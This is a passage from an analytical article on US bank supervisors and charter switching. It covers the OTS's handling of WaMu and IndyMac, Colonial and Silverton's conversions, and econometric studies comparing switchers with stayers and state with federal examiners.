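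Emails listed in the exhibits to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010) illustrate the OTS's day-to-day dealings with WaMu. In January 2006 an OTS official wrote that the agency had to rely on "our relationship" with WaMu and on the thrift's understanding that examiners were uncomfortable with its lending. In May 2006 a WaMu employee reported that a colleague had persuaded the OTS "to see the light" and soften a criticism of its underwriting. In July 2008, five months after the OTS had finally cut the rating to 3, the writer of an email between the agency and WaMu remarked that anyone looking over their shoulders would be surprised that they had no memorandum of understanding, a written agreement to correct problems.

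The OTS took two enforcement actions against WaMu, both in 2008. The first was a resolution by WaMu's board in March. WaMu drafted it, and the OTS's western regional director approved it although two of his managers objected that it required no specific corrections. The second was a memorandum of understanding. The FDIC wanted it to require $5 billion in new capital, but the OTS thought the figure rested on a flawed model and accepted a contingency plan instead. At WaMu's request, the OTS also dropped a review of the board's performance by outside consultants. It signed the memorandum on September 7, less than three weeks before it closed the thrift. Levin called the memorandum the first formal action against WaMu, while Thorson classed both actions as informal. Thorson's description fits the OTS's practice, under which such memorandums were neither public nor enforceable in court.

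#### Three explanations for the delay

Examiners told Thorson's staff that they had not cut the rating sooner because WaMu was making money and its loans were performing, so a downgrade would have been hard to justify. The examiner in charge had similarly written in 2005 that his team could do little more than keep "constantly nagging" because the thrift had not yet suffered losses. Under the OTS's own handbook, examiners did not need to wait for losses before acting. A supervisor whose budget did not depend on the thrift's fees could have made the same mistake.

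A second explanation is that the OTS favoured light supervision for all its thrifts. It gave them all extra time to comply with the 2006 mortgage guidance, which the other agencies told their banks to follow promptly. WaMu had calculated that compliance would cut its loan volume by 33 percent. The OTS had already used data from WaMu to argue within the government against strict standards, so its general preference for light supervision is hard to separate from the interests of its largest thrift.

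The third is dependence on WaMu. Ron Cathcart, WaMu's chief risk officer in the later years, testified that the OTS was more tolerant than other regulators he had dealt with. His predecessor, Jim Vanasek, could not explain why senior officials had not taken a tougher line after so many negative findings, and suspected either tolerance or political influence. Both men had some reason to spread the blame because they had worked for WaMu, but they were also complaining that their own employer had been treated too leniently. Thorson's testimony and Levin's statement do not describe any threat by WaMu to change charters, so if fear of losing WaMu influenced the OTS, it did so without an explicit threat.

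#### Keeping the insurer out

The FDIC had more to lose than any other agency because it insured WaMu's $188 billion in deposits with a fund of about $45 billion. Its examiners asked for access to WaMu every year from 2005 to 2008. In 2005 the OTS let them in but would not let them review the group's subprime lender. In 2006 it refused at first and relented only after the dispute reached both agencies' headquarters. In 2007 it let them in but withheld the loan files, and in 2008 it objected that nine FDIC examiners were too many. Levin added that the OTS had denied an FDIC examiner access to WaMu's data and refused him space at the bank for several months.

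WaMu's rating of 2 helped the OTS keep out the FDIC, the one agency with a financial reason to challenge a generous rating. The FDIC may examine banks that other agencies supervise, but an agreement among the agencies limited that power for banks rated 1 or 2, according to the FDIC supervision division's reply to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Colonial Bank, Montgomery, Alabama* (2010). In 2006 the OTS's western regional director told his staff there would be "absolutely no FDIC participation" in examinations of such banks. The agencies later rewrote the agreement.

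This resembles the harmful case in Weinberg's model, in which a supervisor collects the fees while an insurer bears the losses. But when the OTS closed WaMu on September 25, 2008, the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase for about $1.9 billion, at no cost to the insurance fund. Thorson thought firmer action in 2006 and 2007 might have reduced the losses but called it speculative to say it would have saved the thrift.

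### Backdated capital at IndyMac

An OTS official helped IndyMac, a failing California thrift, look healthier than it was. In the spring of 2008, IndyMac's auditor, Ernst & Young, proposed accounting adjustments that would have pushed the thrift's capital below 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets as of March 31. Below that level, a thrift no longer counted as "well capitalized" and needed the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits, which are large sums that middlemen place with whichever bank pays the most.

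The following account comes from the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009):

1. On May 9, 2008, IndyMac's chief executive held a conference call with the auditor and the OTS's western regional director, the same official who had approved WaMu's board resolution in March.
2. The chief executive asked whether IndyMac could record money from its parent company as if it had arrived by March 31. The director agreed without asking for documents.
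3. The parent paid in $50 million that day, and IndyMac assigned $18 million of it to the previous quarter. That was the amount it needed to stay above 10 percent.
4. The auditor accepted this treatment solely because the OTS had approved it.

Six weeks later the OTS gave IndyMac the worst possible rating, a 5, and on July 11 it closed the thrift. The failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $10.7 billion.

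The inspector general found the same backdating at five other thrifts. At one, the OTS's senior deputy director had instructed the regional office to have the money backdated. At another, the OTS objected, the thrift went ahead anyway, and the OTS let the entry stand. The OTS discovered the entries afterwards at two more and left them in place, in one case because the deadline for corrections had passed. It made only the fifth thrift reverse the entry. The OTS argued in a letter quoted by American Banker that the payments had not changed the equity that the parent companies reported to investors. That addresses a complaint about misleading shareholders, but the backdating at IndyMac mainly affected the FDIC, which lost its chance to decide on the brokered deposits.

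IndyMac's record differs from Countrywide's, though both are often cited as examples of competition in laxity. The inspector general described the OTS bending a rule for a thrift in trouble, but did not report that IndyMac had sought or threatened to change its charter. An official might bend a rule to keep a fee payer, to avoid presiding over a failure, or because they believed a few weeks would save the thrift. The OTS put the official involved on leave, and he later retired.

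### Colonial Bank leaves the OCC

Colonial Bank of Montgomery, Alabama, changed its federal supervisor three times in eleven years. In June 1997 it moved from the FDIC to the Federal Reserve while keeping its state charter. In August 2003 it took a national charter and came under the OCC. On June 10, 2008, it returned to an Alabama charter and to the FDIC. It failed 14 months later, with $25.2 billion in assets. As of March 2010, the estimated cost to the insurance fund was $3.8 billion.

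Colonial made its last switch just as the OCC was preparing to take action against it. The OCC had rated the bank 2 for years, but in February 2008 it lowered the asset quality rating to 3, and by June it was proposing to cut the overall rating to 3 as well. It had also drafted a cease-and-desist order, a formal and enforceable command to correct unsafe practices. After the switch the OCC no longer supervised the bank, so it never issued the order, and it never wrote up the examination. Alabama's banking department approved the conversion, and the law at the time gave the FDIC no say in it.

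| Date | Supervisor | Overall rating | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | OCC | 2 | Lowers asset quality mark to 3 |
| By June 2008 | OCC | 3 (proposed) | Drafts cease-and-desist order, never issued |
| September 2008 | FDIC and Alabama | 3 | Downgrade, then an informal agreement in December |
| June 2009 | FDIC and Alabama | 4 | Cease-and-desist order |
| August 2009 | FDIC and Alabama | 5 | Temporary order; Alabama closes the bank |

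Switching charters did not get Colonial a lenient supervisor for long. The FDIC and Alabama's regulator promptly met with the OCC to learn what it had found, kept examiners at the bank continuously and downgraded it within three months. The FDIC Office of Inspector General concluded that, in broad terms, the switch did not significantly delay effective action, but might have if the agencies had not coordinated. The OCC disagreed and thought there had been a delay.

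The OCC's view has some merit. Its draft order dealt mainly with Colonial's mortgage warehouse business, which made short-term loans to mortgage companies until they could sell their mortgages. Among other things, the order would have required Colonial to improve the unit's accounting and make managers responsible for the integrity of its data. The FDIC reviewed the unit in July 2008, but the inspector general's summaries of the December agreement and the June 2009 order do not list it among the areas covered. The business grew from $3.3 billion at the end of 2007 to $5.2 billion in June 2009. Fraud involving its largest customer, the mortgage company Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, caused an estimated $1.7 billion of losses. Nobody can say whether the OCC's order would have exposed the fraud, but a year passed between the draft and the first formal order by any regulator.

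The OCC was not especially strict with Colonial either. From 2003 to 2005 it noted the bank's heavy lending to property developers but thought the variety of loans and locations offset the risk. In January 2007 it praised the quality of a securities portfolio on which the FDIC later lost $760 million. The documents don't quote anyone at Colonial explaining why it left the OCC. Alabama's regulators said the bank had viewed attempts to limit its property lending as micromanagement, which suggests a motive, though the timing of the switch is stronger evidence of one.

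### Silverton and the agency that wants a new bank

Silverton Bank of Atlanta moved the other way, from a Georgia charter to a national one, and it was not escaping an enforcement action. The Atlanta Fed rated it 2 overall and gave its asset quality the top mark. Scott thought agencies cared more about keeping banks than attracting them, but Silverton's case illustrates that an agency can also be too eager to attract a new one.

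Before approving a conversion, the OCC examines the bank. According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silverton Bank, N.A* (2010), OCC examiners visited Silverton in May 2007 and found weak controls over lending, an underqualified chief credit officer and no adequate capital plan. Commercial property loans were 369 percent of capital at the end of 2006, and OCC guidance called for closer analysis above 300 percent where such lending was growing fast. Under its licensing manual, the OCC would normally deny a conversion if it found significant weaknesses. Some staff had reservations, and the examiners questioned whether it was prudent to admit the bank while the property market was falling. Nobody objected, however, and the OCC approved the conversion in August 2007.

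For the next 90 days, no examiner was in charge of the bank. The OCC had reorganised its field offices, and the examiner who knew Silverton's problems no longer covered its territory. The OCC's first full examination began in June 2008, more than 17 months after the Atlanta Fed and Georgia had completed theirs, although OCC guidance set a limit of 12. Examiners found that Silverton had corrected none of the earlier problems. The bank's assets had meanwhile grown from $2.0 billion at the end of 2006 to more than $3 billion. The OCC closed Silverton on May 1, 2009, at an estimated cost to the FDIC of $1.26 billion, about half of it from a temporary guarantee programme outside the main insurance fund.

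The OCC reviewed its own decision and called it flawed. It concluded that it needed to "ensure objectivity" about new charters, particularly when an incoming bank would be the largest in its field office. This is a rare admission that an applicant's size might cloud an agency's judgment. The OCC had also trusted the Atlanta Fed's generous rating of the bank. The gap in supervision was a separate problem. Every switch puts a bank under supervisors who know it less well, which creates a risk even when nobody means to be lenient. The inspector general thought that swifter action might have reduced the loss but probably would not have prevented the failure.

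### Similar failures without a switch

These cases are not a random sample. An inspector general must review a bank failure when it costs the insurance fund more than $25 million or 2 percent of the bank's assets, whichever is greater, but no law requires a review of a bank that switched supervisors and prospered. JPMorgan Chase, HSBC and Fifth Third all changed charters without failing, and no comparable file records what their executives said about the regulators they were leaving.

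The same reviews found that regulators also acted late at banks not cited as examples of charter switching. The Treasury Office of Inspector General reported that the OCC (at ANB Financial, First National Bank of Nevada and First Heritage Bank) and the OTS (at IndyMac) had examined the banks regularly and identified their problems, but had been slow to enforce corrections. The FDIC Office of Inspector General reported that strong earnings at Columbian, a bank supervised by the FDIC, overshadowed examiners' concerns until the economy turned. The OTS's examiners said almost the same thing about WaMu, but the FDIC did not depend on Columbian for fees.

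As of April 2010, Thorson had counted 65 failures since September 2007 among institutions that the OCC or the OTS supervised, and his office had completed eight loss reviews of thrifts and nine of national banks. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *OTS Annual Report 2009* (2009) put thrift failures at 17 from 2008 to the end of fiscal 2009. These counts do not show which agency was more lenient, because thrifts concentrated on home loans and would have suffered badly in a housing crash under any supervisor. Lenders under other supervisors also made risky loans. The FCIC describes a confidential study by the Federal Reserve and other agencies of six companies that together made almost half of the country's mortgages. The study found a rapid increase in very risky loans. Washington Mutual was the only thrift among the six, and the Federal Reserve supervised the parents of the other five, including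 Countrywide.

### The Washington Post's count of switches

About 240 banks had moved from federal to state charters since 2000, and at least 30 of them had been facing federal regulatory action, according to a January 2009 Washington Post count reported in ABA Journal's *Banks Avoided Federal Action by Switching to State Oversight*. The count did not depend on which banks had failed. One of the 30 was Commerce Bank/Harrisburg in Pennsylvania, which federal regulators ordered in February 2008 to limit its dealings with companies owned by its officers and directors. The bank applied for a state charter, which Pennsylvania granted that November, and the company said the federal limits then no longer applied. *Solid Post Reporting on Regulation* (Chittum, 2009) quoted the case and the newspaper's view that such banks were only part of a broader pattern.

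The count of 30 banks that switched under pressure is probably too low. Regulators publish only their most serious orders, and some banks left before receiving one. Colonial, one of the 240, left while the OCC's order was still a draft, so a search for public actions would have missed it. The count also leaves out moves to a federal charter, such as Silverton's, and moves between federal agencies, such as Countrywide's.

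Even so, the number does not show that banks in trouble were more likely to switch without a comparison to the national banks that stayed. If 4 percent of those were under public orders in a typical year, a share of 12 percent among the banks that left would be striking. If the share were 12 percent in both groups, trouble would have had no visible connection with leaving. The published accounts of the Post's work do not give the share for banks that stayed, so both figures for them are hypothetical.

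The other seven-eighths of the switchers may have had more ordinary motives, such as lower state fees. The banking commissioner of Texas, a popular destination, defended his state's safeguards and said that a bank with a past problem had to be addressing it, according to Newser's summary of the article. A state that took over supervision of a troubled bank could also impose its own order, as Alabama and the FDIC did at Colonial. The number of banks that left an order behind therefore shows only how many had the opportunity to escape one. Finding out how many did would require comparing their later ratings and failures.

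## Statistical studies of banks that changed charter

Economists have compared banks that switched charters with banks that stayed, to find out whether the switchers escaped proper supervision. The comparison starts with a count of switches. GAO's *OCC Preemption Rules* (2006) found 3,163 changes between state and federal charters from 1990 to 2004. Its summary page gives this as less than 2 percent of the nation's banks, but the country had about 7,500 banks in 2005, so 2 percent must be a yearly rate. In 1997 alone, 2.4 percent of banks moved to the federal charter.

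Most of these changes had little to do with picking a supervisor. About three-quarters came from mergers between banks with different charters, and only 810, or 54 a year, were conversions. States gained 471 banks through conversions and the OCC gained 339. Rosen's average of 85 switches a year is higher because he also counted some switches after mergers and state banks that joined or left the Federal Reserve System without changing charter.

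### A few large banks

Assets moved between charters in a different pattern from the number of banks. From 1990 to 2003, conversions moved about $55 billion more to state charters than to the federal one. In 2004, JPMorgan Chase moved about $649 billion, almost 8 percent of American bank assets, to the OCC, and HSBC also switched to a national charter. National banks' share of bank assets, which had averaged 56 percent since 1992, rose to 67 percent that year. GAO could not tell whether the OCC's new preemption rules contributed to the shift, because mergers and interstate expansion were changing the industry at the same time.

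Small banks kept moving from national to state charters. American Banker's *Two-Decade Trend Squeezes Choice From Dual Banking System* reported that nearly 300 banks had made that switch since 2000, while 92 had gone from state to national. Jeff Gerhart, whose Nebraska bank was among those that left the national system, worried about a system in which the states charter small banks and the OCC charters large ones.

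For a supervisor funded by assessments, the assets of the banks it supervises matter much more than the number of banks. On the OCC's 2004 fee schedule, a soundly rated bank with $649 billion in assets owed about $22 million every six months, as much as 1,000 banks with $100 million each combined. Conversions had generally changed the OCC's assessment revenue by less than 1 percent, but in December 2004 they raised it by about 8 percent, or $23 million, nearly all of it from one bank.

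By then the 20 largest national banks, out of about 1,900, were paying 57 percent of the OCC's assessments. A state can depend even more heavily on a single bank. GAO estimated that losing the largest bank would reduce the banking department's assessment revenue by 43 percent in one state it visited and by 39 percent in another. The OCC could absorb such a loss more easily because it kept a reserve of 49 percent of its annual budget.

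If fees do make supervisors lenient, the effect should therefore be strongest at a handful of very large banks. In 27 years of data, Rosen found only 14 switches by banks with more than $10 billion in assets, so the studies of switching are mostly about small banks and provide little evidence about the largest ones.

### Which banks switch

The OCC had an interest in why banks were leaving it. Its economist Whalen (2002) observed in *Charter Flips by National Banks* that switching seemed to have become more frequent over the previous decade and that hardly anyone had studied it. According to Rosen, Whalen found lower returns and higher risk at banks that changed charter but did not follow their performance afterwards.

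Rosen's own 2005 article gives a milder picture. He excluded switches that followed a merger and compared the remaining 1,246 switchers with banks that never switched. In the year before they moved, the switchers earned the same average return on assets as the others, 0.93 percent, so a supervisor could not have picked them out by their profits. They were somewhat riskier on most measures, with slightly less capital (8.7 percent of assets against 9.2 percent) and slightly more loans, but they had written off fewer bad loans.

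Corporate structure predicted switching better than risk did. A smaller bank in a holding company was much more likely to switch if its charter differed from that of the company's lead bank. This supports managers, including Fifth Third's, who say they want one set of rules.

In his 2001 working paper, Rosen tested whether banks were leaving examiners who discouraged change because they wanted a quiet life. He divided each bank's loans into seven types, such as home mortgages and consumer loans, and added up how much the share of each type had changed over two years. Banks in the top quarter for change were more likely to switch, and those in the bottom quarter were less likely. Large changes in the measures of risk also made switching more likely, whether risk went up or down. If banks switched only to get permission to take more risk, those that had sharply reduced it should have been less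 likely to switch.

Rosen read this as support for the quiet-life theory. He also found that banks joining different agencies were expanding different kinds of lending, which suggests that each agency had its specialties. But he had no record of what examiners said, so he couldn't distinguish obstructive examiners from those who may have had good reasons to object to a bank rapidly changing its loans.

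From 1983 to 1999 the Federal Reserve gained about 300 more switchers than its share of banks would predict, and the OCC lost about 300 more. The Federal Reserve might have been more lenient, but it also charged nothing for examinations, so the direction of the switches doesn't show whether banks were seeking leniency.

### Risk and return after a switch

Rosen reported in a working paper that banks' return on equity averaged 9.98 percent in the year before a switch and 11.43 percent in the year after. Once he controlled for other influences, most of the gain came at least two years after the switch. Nonperforming loans, on which borrowers have fallen behind, declined as a share of all loans.

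In the 2005 article, Rosen tracked banks for five years before and five years after a switch and compared them with similar banks that never switched. Return on assets rose by 0.09 percentage points between the year before the switch and the fifth year after it, about a tenth of the average return. Capital as a share of assets fell by 0.46 percentage points, or about a twentieth. The Sharpe ratio, which divides a bank's return by how much that return fluctuates, did not change significantly. Rosen concluded that return had grown by more than risk.

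Lower fees cannot account for the gain. A rise of 0.09 percentage points is worth about $9 a year for every $10,000 of assets, while Rosen put the direct cost of supervision at generally less than $4. Either the new supervisor let the bank do something profitable, or the bank was already changing in a way that would have raised its profits anyway.

Banks that switched between 1977 and 1991 earned no more afterwards, while those that switched between 1992 and 2003 raised their return on assets by 0.21 percentage points. A race to the bottom would lead banks to take more risk without earning higher returns, and neither period clearly shows this.

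Rosen then checked for failures, in two ways that gave different answers:

- He asked whether recent switchers failed more often than other banks with the same current finances. Over the whole period they did not. But for banks that switched after 1991, the odds of failing within five years were about twice as high.
- He used each bank's finances in the year it switched to predict its chance of failing in the next five years. Banks that switched between 1992 and 2001 had a predicted failure rate of 0.30 percent and an actual rate of 0.17 percent, which is not a statistically significant difference.

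Rosen thought the first result was misleading. Switchers became more profitable after 1991, so that test compared them with other highly profitable banks, which seldom fail. The second test compared them with banks that had resembled them before the switch, and by that comparison switching had not made them riskier. He concluded that competition among supervisors had been beneficial in the later period.

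That conclusion rests on very few failures and a calm period. Rosen counted 1,028 switches from 1992 to 2001, so a failure rate of 0.17 percent is about two banks. His failure data end in 2004, before the housing crash. A bank that makes risky loans in good years reports higher profits until the loans go bad, so the gains he found could have come from better management or from risks that had not yet caused losses.

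### Ratings before and after a switch

Rezende had data from the crisis years and asked more directly whether a bank that changes charter gets a better CAMELS rating than it would have got by staying. His sample covers more than 86,000 on-site examinations, from 1993 to 2012, of banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets. Only 386 of the examinations came within about a year of a switch. In 288 of those the bank had left the OCC for a state charter, and in the other 98 it had left a state charter for the OCC.

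A bank's rating change depended on its initial rating. Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at their next examination, compared with roughly two-thirds of those that switched. Among state banks rated 3, about a third of those that stayed and half of those that switched improved. The gap was even larger at banks rated 4 or 5, though very few of them switched.

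Banks with the top rating of 1, by contrast, were less likely to keep it if they switched charters. State banks that kept their charter were twice as likely to stay at 1 as those that took a national charter. Switching seems to have pulled ratings toward 2, the most common rating. Examiners would produce this pattern if they gave ordinary ratings to banks they did not know well, whereas a supervisor trying to please newcomers would be unlikely to downgrade the best of them.

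Vineyard Bank may have received too favorable a rating because its new regulator lacked information. The OCC rated it 2 before admitting it in 2006. An OCC official later said the agency had not known about some of the steps Vineyard's previous supervisors had taken to deal with its problems, and thought that knowing about them would have affected the rating. Vineyard failed in 2009. The insurance fund is no better off if a weak bank gets a 2 through ignorance instead of leniency, but agencies can reduce ignorance by sharing files, without giving up competition.

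Two explanations are more innocent. Agencies are supposed to turn away unsafe applicants, so the banks that switch may be the better ones. Agencies may also differ in how they rate some kinds of bank, in which case banks would tend to move to whichever agency rates their kind best, even if it treats newcomers and existing banks alike.

Rezende tried to rule out the first explanation by comparing similar banks. He controlled for each bank's previous rating, size, recent mergers, state, year and 14 financial ratios. For a typical national bank, switching to a state charter cut the chance of a rating of 3, 4 or 5 from 12 percent to 5 percent. For a typical state bank, switching to a national charter cut it from 13 percent to 4 percent.

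#### Fees as an instrument

Switchers may still differ from other banks in ways the data do not record, such as the quality of their managers. Economists often address this with an instrument, something that makes some firms more likely to make a choice but affects the outcome in no other way. If an instrument leads some banks to switch, and they then get better ratings, the switch is probably the reason.

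Rezende's instrument was the supervisory fees each bank would have paid the OCC and its state if it had a good rating and no sister banks, so that only its size mattered. He could not use the fees banks actually paid because the OCC charges badly rated banks more. Size might also affect ratings, so he controlled for it with a smooth curve. The remaining variation in fees came from differences between states and years, and from jumps and bends in the fee schedules that a smooth curve cannot fit.

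New York's 2012 fee schedule jumped at $50 million in assets. A state bank just below that size paid about $13,000 a year, and one just above it paid about $37,000. The OCC charged a bank of that size about $31,000. A bank just below the line would therefore have saved about $18,000 a year by choosing the state, while a nearly identical bank just above it would have saved about $6,000 by choosing the OCC.

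Banks responded to fees, mainly those their current supervisor charged. Rezende estimated that if the OCC's fees rose relative to a state's by 15 cents per $1,000 of assets, a typical amount of variation, the share of national banks converting each year would rise from 1.59 to 2.22 percent. The fees banks would face after switching had no clear effect.

He then used a bivariate probit model to estimate the decision to switch and the rating together, allowing a bank's hidden traits to influence both. In this model, switching in either direction cut the chance of a bad rating to almost zero. The results also implied that the banks most inclined to switch had hidden traits that led to worse ratings. Charter shopping would produce this pattern, which contradicts the idea that switchers were simply better banks.

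| | National to state charter | State to national charter |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations after a switch | 288 | 98 |
| Rated 3, 4 or 5, banks that stayed | 11.8% | 13.0% |
| Rated 3, 4 or 5, banks that switched | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Simple model: effect of switching on chance of a bad rating | 12% to 5% | 13% to 4% |
| Model with fees as instrument | 12% to almost zero | 14% to almost zero |

#### Weak points in the estimates

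These percentages are based on small numbers. Only 21 of the 386 examinations after a switch ended in a rating of 3 or worse. If switchers had received bad ratings as often as stayers, about 47 would have.

The fees also explain little of the estimated drop from 5 percent to almost zero. When Rezende replaced one set of fees with another, the estimated effect barely changed, and he concluded that his two models gave different results mostly because of their mathematical form. The bivariate probit assumes that hidden influences on switching and on ratings follow a joint bell curve, which lets it produce an estimate without any instrument. The fees mainly made the estimates more precise. In one version for state banks, the estimated correlation between the hidden influences was exactly 1, the highest possible value, which usually means that the data can't determine it. The simple model's reduction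 of 7 to 9 percentage points is a safer figure, though that model doesn't account for hidden differences.

Rezende had the OCC's fee schedules for each year, but only the 2013 schedules for the states. He applied these back to 1993, although he knew that some had changed. Errors like these usually weaken an instrument instead of creating a false result, and for national banks he got almost the same answer from the OCC's fees alone. For state banks, however, only the state fees clearly predicted a switch, so those results depend on the poorer data.

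Rezende excluded banks with more than $500 million in assets because fees are too small a share of a large bank's assets to influence its choice. This leaves out Colonial, Countrywide and JPMorgan Chase. A large bank's fees probably matter a great deal to its supervisor, however, while a small bank that leaves takes away very little revenue. If supervisors were lenient to protect their budgets, they would have the least reason to be lenient toward the banks in Rezende's sample. Leniency toward large banks could be greater than his estimates suggest, or their supervisors might watch them too closely for a switch to make much difference.

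### Failures among equally rated banks

If switching charter gets a bank a better rating than it deserves, switchers should fail more often than other banks with the same rating. Rezende tested this on banks of all sizes. Among banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, those that had changed charter in the previous four years were about three times as likely to fail by 2012 as those that had not. Among banks rated 2, switchers were about 50 percent more likely to fail.

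A fuller model covered 10,352 banks, of which 289 failed or needed help from the FDIC between 1998 and 2012. After controlling for ratings and finances, Rezende found that banks that had switched charter in the past four years were 173 percent more likely to fail in a given year. For a typical bank, that raises the yearly risk from 0.27 percent to 0.74 percent. Judging by Rezende's standard error, the true risk for switchers could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 6 times that of other banks.

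When Rezende left ratings out of the model, switchers were 117 percent more likely to fail, a difference just short of statistical significance. He took this as further support for his argument, because switching predicted failure better once ratings were held constant, but the two estimates are too imprecise to tell apart. Without ratings, a plausible range for switchers' risk of failure is about 1 to 5 times that of stayers, nearly the same as the range with ratings.

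None of this shows that switching causes banks to fail, as both Rezende and Rosen point out. Managers who expect trouble have more reason to leave their supervisor, and their banks might have failed anyway. That matters less for whether switchers' ratings were too generous, because an accurate rating should already reflect most of the trouble. But examiners don't design CAMELS ratings to predict failure, as Rezende also notes, so switchers might fail somewhat more often than equally rated stayers even if examiners treated both groups the same.

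### Leniency toward banks that stay

Comparing switchers with stayers captures the full effect of competition only if competition doesn't change how stayers are supervised. Rezende doubted this, since supervisors might also go easier on banks they want to keep. A bank that won a better rating by threatening to switch would count as a stayer in his data. The gap between the two groups would then be smaller than the full effect of competition, and could disappear if supervisors matched every rival's offer.

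Rosen had the same difficulty with the benefits, since competition might also improve supervision for banks that never switch charter. He noted that bank profits had risen and failures had fallen over the previous 15 years, which he thought was consistent with competition being beneficial. But the economy affects both, so he called this "at best weak evidence".

Some banks choose their supervisor when they open. *Why Do De Novo Banks Choose a National Charter?* (2010), an OCC working paper, examined more than 1,600 banks founded between 1998 and 2008 and found a clear shift toward state charters after 2003. A founder who picks the more lenient supervisor at the start has no need to switch later, so the bank would count as a stayer in both Rosen's and Rezende's studies.

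## Comparisons of strict and lenient supervisors

Rosen and Rezende both studied banks that had chosen their supervisors, a problem that Rezende's fee instrument only partly solved. A natural experiment avoids this problem because a rule or event outside the banks' control gives similar banks different supervisors, much as a researcher would in a trial.

Economists have found two settings in American banking where they can compare strict and lenient supervisors. State and federal examiners take turns examining the same state-chartered banks, and in July 2011 hundreds of thrifts moved to new supervisors as part of the abolition of the Office of Thrift Supervision.

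### State and federal examiners at the same bank

Until the mid-1990s, a state bank could face both a state and a federal examination in the same year. To reduce this duplication, the Riegle Act of 1994 let federal agencies accept a state's examination in place of their own. State and federal examiners then alternated, usually every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks. Banks do not choose which of the two examines them in a given cycle.

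*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks, after allowing for changes that affected all banks in a given quarter. It uses confidential records of 45,102 examinations at 6,626 state banks from 1996 to 2010. A bank's health has no reason to decline whenever a federal examiner is due, so a consistent difference in ratings comes from the examiners.

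| Rating changes, 1996–2010 | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

Agarwal and colleagues describe federal examiners as downgrading banks almost twice as often as state examiners. Their counts give a ratio of federal to state downgrades of about 1.6 overall and 2.2 for downgrades to 3 or worse. The Federal Reserve was tougher relative to the states than the FDIC was. It made 73 percent of the downgrades at the banks it supervised jointly with the states.

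On average, federal examiners rated a bank about a tenth of a grade worse than state examiners did. Ratings seldom change, so this gap is about a third of the typical variation in one bank's rating over time. The gap was widest for the quality of management, which leaves examiners the most room for judgment, and narrowest for liquidity. The average rating worsened by 0.07 of a grade at a federal examination, then improved by 0.05 at the next state examination.

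Banks' accounts changed when their examiners changed. In the quarters after a federal examination, banks reported about 3 percent more nonperforming loans, slightly more capital, and about 2 percent lower return on assets. Federal examiners were probably making banks report bad loans they already had. Loan growth did not change, so there was no sign that the tougher examiners were restricting credit.

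Some banks' expenses, profits and bad loans began to shift up to two quarters before federal examiners arrived, which suggests that these banks prepared for the tougher visit. If that preparation improved their ratings, the true difference between the examiners is larger than the measured one.

The banks in this sample are mostly small and healthy. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination stay in the rotation. In 1996, the sampled banks had average assets of $95 million if they were outside the Federal Reserve System and $160 million if they were members. This sample also lacks the largest banks.

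### Whether the states were too lenient

A gap between two examiners' ratings does not show which of them is right, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that state leniency was costly. The gap was wider in states where more banks failed, where banks had repaid less of their 2008 bailout money, and where the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at steeper discounts. Banks with a wider gap in their past ratings were also 40 percent more likely to later become "problem banks", those rated 4 or 5.

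The problem-bank result is partly circular. A federal examiner who marks harshly will produce both a wide gap and more ratings of 4 and 5, even if the banks are no worse than others. Failures are a more independent measure, but the failure rate was no longer associated with the gap once all the state measures were included in one comparison. Agarwal and colleagues also concede that they cannot show cause and effect, since lenient supervisors were not randomly assigned to states.

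The start of the rotation gives better evidence that the lenient examiner's turn matters. Agarwal and colleagues compared state banks in the two years before and after their first rotation with similar national banks and thrifts, whose supervision had not changed. The state banks' ratings improved by 0.08 of a grade and their reported bad loans fell. Their costs also fell, as Congress had hoped. A less thorough examiner would have little reason to keep upgrading banks that a more thorough one had just marked down, which weakens the defense that the rotation sensibly saves effort by alternating a quick state check with a thorough federal one.

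Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used the same rotation to study the 2008 crisis. Some banks happened to be due for a federal examination early in the crisis and others for a state one. Examiners soon became so stretched that they concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled, so a bank that drew the stricter examiner at the start faced stricter supervision throughout the crisis.

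Strict supervision raised the chance that a bank would fail by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3.4 percent. Strictly supervised banks that failed also closed about a year sooner. The FDIC's losses on them were lower by about 9 percent of the bank's assets, compared with an average loss of 23 percent. These banks had paid out less in dividends and had less time to gamble on a recovery, and some were probably healthier when supervisors closed them.

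Supervisors nearly always decide when a bank closes, so a strict supervisor may have more failures on its record than a lenient one that keeps insolvent banks open. The cost to the insurance fund is therefore a better measure of leniency than the number of failures, though still an incomplete one. Correia and colleagues found that strictness reduced the cost per failure, but strictness also caused more failures, so these two figures alone do not establish that the fund paid less overall.

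During the crisis, banks under stricter supervision also cut lending of every kind, including business loans with relatively low default rates, and reduced staff and branches. Correia and colleagues conclude that some temporary leniency can be worthwhile if it keeps banks lending.

### Why state examiners were more lenient

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations: that state supervisors care more about the local economy, that they lack resources, and that the industry has captured them.

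The local economy mattered most. In a state with high unemployment (one standard deviation above the average), the gap between federal and state ratings was about 50 percent wider. Slow growth in house prices widened it by about 20 percent. A state supervisor may hesitate to act against a local bank when closing it would cost jobs and credit, but a downturn is when supervisors most need to act against weak banks. This kind of leniency doesn't require competition for banks, because a state banking department with no fear of losing one could still want to protect local employers.

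The evidence on resources is weaker. The gap was somewhat narrower in states that spent more of their budget on training and had more experienced examiners, but these links were only marginally significant. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget relative to bank assets made no visible difference.

Agarwal and colleagues tested for a "revolving door", in which examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them. They collected the résumés of former state examiners from a networking website and calculated the share in each state who had moved to jobs in finance. States with a higher share were less lenient, the opposite of what a revolving door would produce. Agarwal and colleagues took this to mean that those states had better examiners, whom banks wanted to hire. That is plausible, but it makes the same number evidence both for the resources explanation and against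 capture. Measures of public corruption, such as convictions of officials, were unrelated to leniency.

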